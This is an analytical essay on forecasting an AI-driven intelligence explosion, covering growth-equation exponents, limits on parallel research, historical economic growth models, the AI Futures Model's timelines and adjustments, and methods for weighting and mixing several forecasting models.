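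Davidson and Houlden's finding that retraining time hardly changed their results is consistent with this. They asked how much progress would fit into a year or a few months, and a minimum length for each round makes little difference until growth would otherwise have made the rounds shorter than that.

### What measurements can show

The exponent p in the simple growth equation is constant, so measuring it over any stretch of progress gives its value for all later stretches. In a more general equation, the exponent can change as A rises. For example, if the rate is A log A, the local exponent, meaning the value of p measured around a given level of A, is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.22 when A is 100 and 1.07 when A is a million. Someone measuring it would always get a value above 1, and would wrongly predict a singularity if they assumed the rate was a power of A. Someone who measured an exponent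 below 1 could wrongly rule out a singularity, because the feedback might strengthen later.

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, it rises about 310-fold in a year but never becomes infinite. The choice of unit can also determine whether growth looks faster than exponential, although taking logarithms cannot create or remove a singularity.

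Ord still counts a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Changes in the exponent and how far the generation time could fall are also evidence. But if the true values are near a borderline, available measures of AI capability are too noisy to show which side the values are on.

The conclusion concerns only an end point that hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach. A forecaster asking whether progress will be faster in two years needs to know the exponent only over the range that A will cover by then. Recent measurements are direct evidence about that exponent, provided the range isn't too far from the one they came from. In a fast takeoff, though, A could leave the measured range within months.

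### Limits on working in parallel

Research can go faster if each round is shorter or if more researchers work on it. The Jones-type equation allows for duplicated effort, but it still implies that research could reach any speed with enough researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

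AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. Some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Trammell uses "parallelisation technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

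Replacing E in the Jones-type equation with the smaller of E and a cap Q illustrates the effect. This example uses Davidson and Houlden's median values for λ (0.6) and β (0.25) and assumes no shortage of computing power. As before, the number of automated researchers doubles whenever A doubles.

| Rise in the cap Q when A doubles | Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
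|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 1.35 | 78% |
| 62% | 1.17 | 89% |
| 33% | 1.00 | 100% |

The rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelisation technology keeps up with the number of researchers, the conventional forecast holds. If it lags somewhat, the explosion still happens but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate then stops rising.

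In the conventional forecast, returns to research (r) above 1 are enough for a software intelligence explosion. Under Trammell's argument, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one without also measuring how fast parallelisation technology improves. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that led to a singularity within six years would also need this measurement.

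Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than the difficulty of using them together. If so, the cap that this difficulty places on progress rarely mattered, and historical growth rates contain little information about it.

One reason to expect a high cap is that AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training, so automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Each system could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without any increase in numbers. Copies of one AI system currently share the same biases, but developers may eventually be able to make them think more differently from each other than humans do. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly disputes that anyone has enough evidence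 to predict when it will happen.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. METR's experiment, in which agents stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending, does not by itself show which effect was responsible.

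Together, the two arguments about delay imply that if some sequence of experimental steps has a minimum length that no technology can reduce, even the most explosive case in the table above leads to very fast growth but not to a singularity.

### One accelerating curve or several eras

Economic history offers a different kind of evidence because it contains a feedback loop that people have long been able to observe. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the simple growth equation to world population, with an exponent of about 2. By extrapolating it, they calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

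*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that von Foerster and his colleagues used 24 historical population estimates, and that their curve stayed close to the real figures until the 1990s. By the end of 2025, the curve implied that population was doubling every six months. The exact day, November 13, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene.

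The margin of error is a good example of parameter uncertainty without model uncertainty. It allowed for some error in the date of the singularity, but not for the possibility that the equation would stop applying. The equation predicted successfully for about three decades, with no sign that it would later fail.

The economist Michael Kremer provided a mechanism in 1993. As Sandberg describes it, technology improves in proportion to the number of people who might have ideas, and population always rises until income per person is back at subsistence. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which Kremer found roughly matched the historical record.

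Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He added random shocks, such as epidemics, that affect all later growth. Using estimates back to 10,000 BCE, he found a growth exponent of 1.55. Most historical observations fell near the middle of the fitted model's predicted range. In the fitted model, the median date at which world product becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69.

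Roodman is not that confident about the world economy, and nobody should be. The figure allows for random shocks but depends on the equation being correct. Roodman notes that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics, and interprets it as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. The economy could shoot upward, perhaps because of AI, or collapse.

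Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model with separate eras of steady exponential growth to a similar record. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | World product doubles every | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020, after a long transition |

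Hanson's model of growth as a series of eras had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which became infinite in 2004. In each era, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next transition were similar, world product would double every one to two and a half weeks. Another version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days.

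The accounts differ about what people should expect to see beforehand. If growth follows a single accelerating curve, it speeds up continuously, and the steady growth of recent generations is a temporary departure from the trend. If history consists of separate eras, growth can look steady for decades and then jump to a much higher rate in less time than one doubling used to take. There may also be no further era, since the fitted curves don't require one.

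Even within Hanson's approach, nearly equal fits lead to different forecasts. A simple sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, 0.1 percentage points worse. Applying the ratios between its past eras to the next one gives doubling times of 18 days, about five weeks, one year or four years.

Both accounts fit partly because Hanson and Roodman judge fit differently. Hanson measured how far the data lie from a smooth curve. In Roodman's model, a shock can push the economy off course for centuries, so long departures from the curve are weaker evidence against it. Hanson's curves also have eight adjustable numbers, far more than a single accelerating curve, so we would expect them to fit better for that reason alone. Even so, the industrial revolution is a difficulty for Roodman's model. In the online discussion of a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman reports that the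 model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

Neither approach has predicted growth well since about 2000. The best single curve in Hanson's comparison reaches infinity by 2004. In Hanson's preferred version, the doubling time falls from roughly 15 years at the time of writing toward 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures world product took 19 years to double after 2000.

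*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) suggests that growth stopped accelerating because people in richer societies began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more people to have ideas. Growth theory combined with this change can explain both the long acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth in leading economies. It also suggests that AI able to do human work could restart the feedback loop between output and ideas, because higher output could then pay for more workers.

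The two accounts are closer on singularities than they look. Roodman points out that if each new era were a hundred times as fast as the last, the era after next could arrive within days and have a doubling time of seconds. Infinitely many such eras would fit into a finite time, so Ord's Zeno condition would hold. Hanson considers an endless series unreasonable and forecasts only one more transition.

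### How much the old data can support

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, questions whether the record supports the single curve. In the discussion of the post, he doubts that one variable, a noise term and a few stable numbers could describe ten thousand years of varied history, and adds that "we may in fact just be very ignorant". He considers Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative, but thinks it more likely that growth within each era was messy and hard to describe, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

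Roodman replied that Garfinkel's critique mainly tested too specific a claim, that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to output (an exponent of 2). Any exponent above 1 gives accelerating growth and a singularity, so evidence against 2 is not evidence against Roodman's 1.55. This is correct, but the (problems with the data remain. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past, and concedes that the data may be too poor for elaborate statistics to add much to verbal argument. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is similarly cautious, concluding that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

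Hanson's estimate of growth in the hunting era rests on thin evidence. Only two of the 54 points in the data series come from before 10,000 BCE: a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and one of about 500,000 in 750,000 BCE. Those two figures alone imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, almost exactly the 224,000 years that Hanson obtained from the fit. An exponential curve can be drawn through any two population figures, so these can't show whether growth between them was exponential. The early figures for world product aren't independent evidence either, because the economic historian Brad De Long derived them from population estimates.

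Lists of historical turning points are also inconclusive. Sandberg describes how the forecaster Theodore Modis collected evolutionary and technological milestones and fitted an S-shaped curve to them, which put the present about halfway up and implied that growth was about to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same milestones and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade.

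## The case for one best model, corrected by judgement

Some forecasters build the most detailed causal model they can, run it, and adjust the result for whatever they think it leaves out. They do this because a causal model specifies what drives progress and how strongly, so critics can dispute it one step at a time. A curve fitted to historical milestones doesn't include an explanation of its shape, which is partly why Modis and Kurzweil could draw opposite conclusions from the same list.

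When a single model's forecast looks wrong, its builders can look for the faulty step. A single model also keeps assumptions consistent. Someone who takes the date of automated coding from one model and the speed of takeoff from another may combine assumptions that cannot both be true. Averaging a six-month takeoff with a ten-year one gives about five years, which neither model predicts.

### Trends and their causes

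In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that past trends are a poor guide once their causes change. He had once asked Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. The chart showed the trend continuing at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

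Yudkowsky thought this got the causes the wrong way round. Computing power doubled about every 18 months because human engineers needed about that long to improve it. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if such minds also needed 18 months to double computing power.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976 about the relationship between inflation and unemployment, which economists had observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the old relationship no longer held. Lucas concluded that economists should model the underlying causes of behaviour, which would stay the same when policy changed. In Yudkowsky's version, human brains of a nearly constant design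 produced all past technology, so trends from that period may not continue after a change in who does the research.

The first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942, shows that causal knowledge can reveal dangers that extrapolation misses. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Extrapolating the earlier neutron counts would have given no warning of this, but Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood the physics and increased the reaction in small steps.

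Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent quantities such as "difficulty" that nobody can measure, and that people should first show that new concepts work where data are plentiful. Psychologists have found that people predict their own projects better from the results of similar past projects than from thinking through the details. Yudkowsky accepts this for something like Christmas shopping, which is much the same every year. But for an intelligence explosion, forecasters disagree about which past events are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the farming and industrial revolutions, and one online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world.

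Causal modellers also disagree, as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ show. But they at least disagree about quantities that researchers can try to measure, whereas it is hard to see what data would settle whether AI is more like farming or Moore's law. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down the curves it believes relate investment in better minds to the resulting gains, and state which curves history has ruled out. He thinks history rules out most regular curves on which self-improvement fizzles. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to stop AI researchers, human engineers' progress should have been slower than exponential, but it wasn't. It would also be an odd coincidence if chips suddenly got much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

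This argument is weaker than it seems. Human engineers achieved exponential progress with a growing workforce. If returns to research (r) are below 1, that record is compatible with a fizzle once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. A slowdown after automation would not have to be a coincidence either, because plentiful research labour could itself make computing power for experiments the bottleneck.

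Yudkowsky's ideal was a set of possible curves, weighted by simplicity and fit with history, and broad enough to include something like the truth. He thought that claiming to know the exact curve would usually overstate our knowledge, and that even the set would probably answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or no. So his proposal supports building one causal framework but gives little support to relying on one equation.

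### How the AI Futures Model works

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In December 2025 the group published a detailed causal model, the AI Futures Model. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, each chose their own numbers for the model, so it produces a separate forecast for each.

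The model has three stages, which share the same equations.

The first stage, coding, ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. To predict when this AI will arrive, the AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's simplest extrapolation plots time horizon against the date, while the AI Futures Model plots it against effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommended, because the predicted growth in time horizon slows if companies add chips more slowly and speeds up if AI accelerates research.

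The second stage covers "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research.

In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The paper defines this as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

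Lifland expects that research taste would drive most of a fast takeoff. With unlimited coding labour, a company would soon be waiting for computing power to run its experiments, but with better taste it would learn more from each experiment. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained when this loop accelerates. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. As in the Jones-type equation, β is the number of doublings of cumulative research effort needed to double software efficiency. Better taste can accelerate progress without more chips or better coding if

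m > β

This is the earlier condition with m in place of λ, so the growth exponent is p = 1 + m − β. Lifland's median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β, so p is about 0.93, just below 1. Each doubling of the speed of research would then take about 20% longer than the last. But the values are uncertain, and taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations. In the other simulations, AI can still reach superintelligence because the model lets the company's stock of chips grow.

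The estimate of m combines a factor of about 3.7, for how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, with data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. The factor was chosen after asking people at AI companies. β was set by simulating AI progress from the 2010s onwards and matching the historical record. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but a reader who doubts one of them can challenge that specific number.

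The model also connects forecasts that separate models would treat as independent. The taste loop is at least as explosive as the one in the group's *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that fully automate coding in 2027. If AI needs relatively little extra effective compute to automate coding, it probably also needs relatively little to go further. Kokotajlo is not sure about this link, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips, which could make it extremely fast.

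### How the authors adjust its output

Each author adjusts the model's output by judgement to produce what they call an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland made his adjustments in December 2025.

| Quantity | Model output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Date by which the Automated Coder is 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
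| Chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the date of the Automated Coder later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, but also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. The takeoff figures rose because the model leaves out that AI might speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with abundant AI labour might also switch to research that needs less computing power.

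These adjustments move forecasts both earlier and later, so they don't simply reflect caution. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median is about 1.5 years later than the model's for the Automated Coder, but about 1.5 years earlier for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030 and widened the range on both sides. He doesn't trust the model very much on timelines, and trusts it even less on takeoff, but he trusts no other single method more. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the numbers in any one model.

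That last opinion is hard to reconcile with relying on one model, since it implies that model uncertainty is the larger problem. Even the most trusted model can deserve less than half of the weight. A forecaster might give 30% to the best model and 17.5% to each of four others, so the others together get 70%.

### What happened when they rebuilt the model

The group's experience with its own models is the best available test of this approach. The model behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With every parameter at its median, the old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later. The group says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

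They traced the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the model's numbers, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| A smaller effect from AI speeding up research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to software progress | 1 year |

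Part of the two-year delay came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. If AI permanently doubles research speed and other inputs grow steadily, growth in the Jones-type equation speeds up, then slows back to its old rate. With Lifland's β, software efficiency ends up about nine times as high as it would have been without the speedup. In the old model, the gap would have widened without limit.

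Lifland credits outside critics, including Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with pointing out problems in the old model. This is good evidence that people can find errors in an explicit model. A forecaster who relied on a feeling that coding automation was two years away could have made the same mistake about diminishing returns without anyone noticing.

But if the new model is closer to the truth, the old one was also much too confident. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model. About three years of the five-year difference came from changes to the equations or from corrected code. Wider ranges for the old model's numbers would not have exposed these errors.

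In April 2025 Lifland put the median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 medians from two versions of the old model, partly because the model might be "confused" or leave out important factors. This judgement moved the forecast towards the even later date that the rebuilt model eventually gave, but not far enough to match it.

Judgement has also been unsteady over longer periods. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2060 in 2021 through 2050, 2038, 2035 and 2032 to 2031 by April 2025, then back to 2035 by the end of that year. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Five revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that Lifland was adjusting too slowly, although such a run could also happen by chance.

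In early 2026 the forecasts moved part of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (Both starting points were slightly earlier than the December figures.) The time horizons of new AI models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

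Part of this shift came from judgement rather than measured trends. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. The effect would be smaller if the doublings were speeding up. So new evidence can change a forecast both through the data that go into the model and through the modeller's opinion of what the data mean.

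The shape of the time horizon curve also depends heavily on opinion. Lifland gives a 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, because an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In December, Kokotajlo replaced this curve with an exponential one and kept the other numbers fixed. This moved the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, a shift as large as the whole effect of rebuilding the model.

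Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well but predict that time horizons become infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend whose extrapolation more of them can agree on. An explicit model shows readers where intuition enters, but it does not make the intuition more reliable.

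More data may not narrow the range quickly. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

These revisions are less damaging than they look, because the median alone is a poor summary of the whole forecast. Lifland's adjusted forecast in December gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, and a shift of a year and a half is small compared with that range.

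### Whether judgement is a hidden mixture

A critic could object that a forecaster who adjusts one model by judgement is really mixing several models without stating the weights. We can test this with Lifland's takeoff figures, where the adjustment raises the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. For an equal mix of the AI Futures Model and a second model to produce the same result, the second model must give a chance of 77%. If the second model gets 30% of the weight, it must give a chance of almost 100%. With any less weight, no second model could produce the adjusted figure.

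So the adjustment is equivalent to giving at least 30% of the weight to something other than the model, and the published numbers do not show which combination of weight and alternative is right. The objection also fits the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, which reports that Lifland gave some weight to "other heuristics and alternative models" in his April 2025 figures.

The modellers say their overall views are only partly based on the model, and argue that writing a model down makes explicit some of the weighing that would otherwise happen in their heads. They publish the model's output separately from their adjusted forecasts and give reasons for the main changes, so a reader who rejects a reason can go back to the unadjusted figure.

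This reply works best when the model has a known omission. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, and Lifland thinks that including it would bring superintelligence within three years in more of the cases where the software loop is weak. Raising the chance of takeoff within three years from 43% to 60% means moving about three in ten of the slower takeoffs under that threshold. This corrects a specific part of one model and does not require blending it with an incompatible one.

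The reply is weaker for the adjustment that allows for unknown mistakes. Lifland is giving weight to models that nobody has written down, and readers cannot check whether 18 months is the right amount. Mixing the published models would not fully solve this problem, because they could all share the same mistake, but it would show how much the forecast depends on the choice among them. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was itself combining three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, with stated weights, though Lifland still moved the result later to allow for unknown mistakes.

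## The case for weighting several models and mixing their forecasts

Instead of correcting one model by judgement, a forecaster can state how much weight each of several models deserves and calculate the result. A model's weight is the probability that it is the right one for the question, so the weights add up to 1. A mixture forecast multiplies each model's answer by its weight and adds up the products:

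probability of the event = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + w₃ × P₃ + …

Suppose three models put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%, 30% and 70%, and a forecaster weights the models 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mixture forecast is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.14, or 28%.

A mixture of forecasts averages their probabilities rather than their predicted takeoff lengths. If one model predicts a six-month takeoff and another a ten-year one, an equal mixture gives each a 50% chance and gives almost no chance to a five-year takeoff. A forecaster who publishes only the mean, which is about five years, hides both likely outcomes behind an unlikely one.

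Forecasts can be mixed only if they are for the same event, and those from published models seldom are. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is the chance of three years of AI progress within one year, while the AI Futures Model's 43% is the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder. Anyone who wants to mix them has to rerun at least one of the models so that both forecast the same event.

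### The spread between models

Mixing usually gives a wider forecast than any one model does, and statisticians can calculate how much wider. They measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean (the standard deviation is its square root). For a mixture,

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their central forecasts

Suppose three models forecast how many years remain until AI can do all AI research.

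| Model | Weight | Central forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3 years | 1 year |
| B | 0.4 | 6 years | 2 years |
| C | 0.2 | 15 years | 4 years |

The mean of the mixture is 6.6 years. The average variance within the models is 5.2 and the variance between them is 19.4, so the total is 24.6 and the standard deviation is about five years. A forecaster who chose model A would report a standard deviation of one year. Better data on each model's parameters could reduce only the variance within the models, which is about a fifth of the total.

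### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even someone with only one model has two cases to consider, because the model might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

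P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same formula works for less extreme numbers. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 1% chance, the model has a 10% chance of being broken, and the outcome has a 20% chance if it is. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

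Flaws in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has an 86% chance of being sound.

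They also point out that the correction hardly changes a moderate probability, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. But this is true only when a flaw is unlikely, and the chance that a model of takeoff has the wrong form is far higher than one in a thousand. If a model gives a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, it might have a 40% chance of being wrong, in which case the true figure would be 15%. Weighting the two figures lowers the forecast to 42%.

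An extreme probability changes greatly once we allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Roodman's fitted model gave a probability of about 10^−69 that world product never becomes infinite. If there is a 10% chance that the equation is wrong, and a 50% chance in that case that world product stays finite, the overall probability that it stays finite is 5%, and the model's 10^−69 adds virtually nothing to it.

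A possible flaw in a model does not always change the answer. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who holds a lottery ticket. The lottery may be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays the same. The effect of a possible flaw depends on the probability a forecaster would give if the model were wrong. That probability is easy to work out for a lottery, but for takeoff people disagree about it nearly as much as they disagree about the models.

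A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Using models that share data or equations reduces the risk by much less.

### Several perspectives or one chain of reasoning

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader case for using several models. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, they consider the question from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar cases, and weigh the conclusions against each other.

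Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that a single bad step can ruin the result. He mentions Hanson's ten-step argument for having one's body frozen after death, which gives each step a probability of 50–80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one step's probability should have been one in 100,000, the chance is about one in five million, and checking the other nine estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake.

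Cluster thinking caps how much any uncertain perspective can count, which limits the damage if that perspective is wrong. In Karnofsky's version, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The weight depends on robustness, roughly the chance that a conclusion would stay much the same if someone improved the model behind it. By this standard, the AI Futures Project's old timelines model deserved fairly little weight, because improving it moved its forecast by three to five years.

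Mixing probabilities limits each model's influence in a similar way. A model with a weight of 10% can contribute at most ten percentage points to the combined probability, however extreme its answer. Averaging quantities has no such limit, so if a forecaster gives a 5% weight to a model in which world product becomes infinite by 2047, the average forecast of world product in 2050 is infinite. Someone who wants the protection that Karnofsky describes should therefore mix the probabilities of specific events rather than average amounts.

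Karnofsky also cites the statistician Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the accuracy of combined forecasts. However, he claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which is not the same as more accurate beliefs. A donor can use it to choose a charity without settling how likely space colonisation is, but someone forecasting takeoff has to produce a probability.

GiveWell's Karnofsky also thinks that understanding an issue very deeply often requires sequence thinking, and that such understanding includes the ability to predict well in radically unfamiliar situations, where familiar patterns may not apply. Takeoff would be such a situation. This supports building detailed causal models and giving real weight to the best of them, but it does not show that any one model deserves all the weight.

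Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, applied the idea to the dispute between inside and outside views that divided Yudkowsky and Hanson. An inside view predicts from a detailed picture of how something works, as when someone estimates how long a project will take by breaking it into steps. An outside view ignores the details and assumes that the case will turn out like similar ones. Muehlhauser proposed combining models of both kinds, as statisticians and machine learning researchers often do, and then adjusting the result. A forecaster could then give some weight to both farming and Moore's law as comparisons for AI, instead of choosing between them.

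### Early mixtures

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used this approach in a draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra used six "anchors", most of them taken from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Three were based on the size of neural networks and the length of the tasks they would have to learn, and the last was based on the size of the human genome.

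| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Neural network, short tasks | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| Human lifetime | 5% |
| None of these | 10% |

The combined forecast had a median of about 2050. The anchors were many orders of magnitude apart, so the mixture was much wider than a forecast from any one of them. But all six were combined with the same projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. If AI companies increased spending faster than Cotra assumed, the forecast would be too late whichever anchor was right.

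Davidson's 2021 report on economic growth mixed three accounts of growth to assess whether world product might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. In one, growth continues at roughly its recent rate. In another, AI restarts the old feedback between output and ideas, and growth accelerates. The third is that economists understand long-run growth too poorly to rule out either. These accounts differ on what causes growth, which is closer to model uncertainty than the differences over one input that Cotra mixed.

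### The August 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Model originally used time horizon to set one number, the effective compute that an Automated Coder would require. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model relies more on uplift and has 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33.

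*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways of setting the same number. The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

A simple version uses Kokotajlo's median estimates of a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

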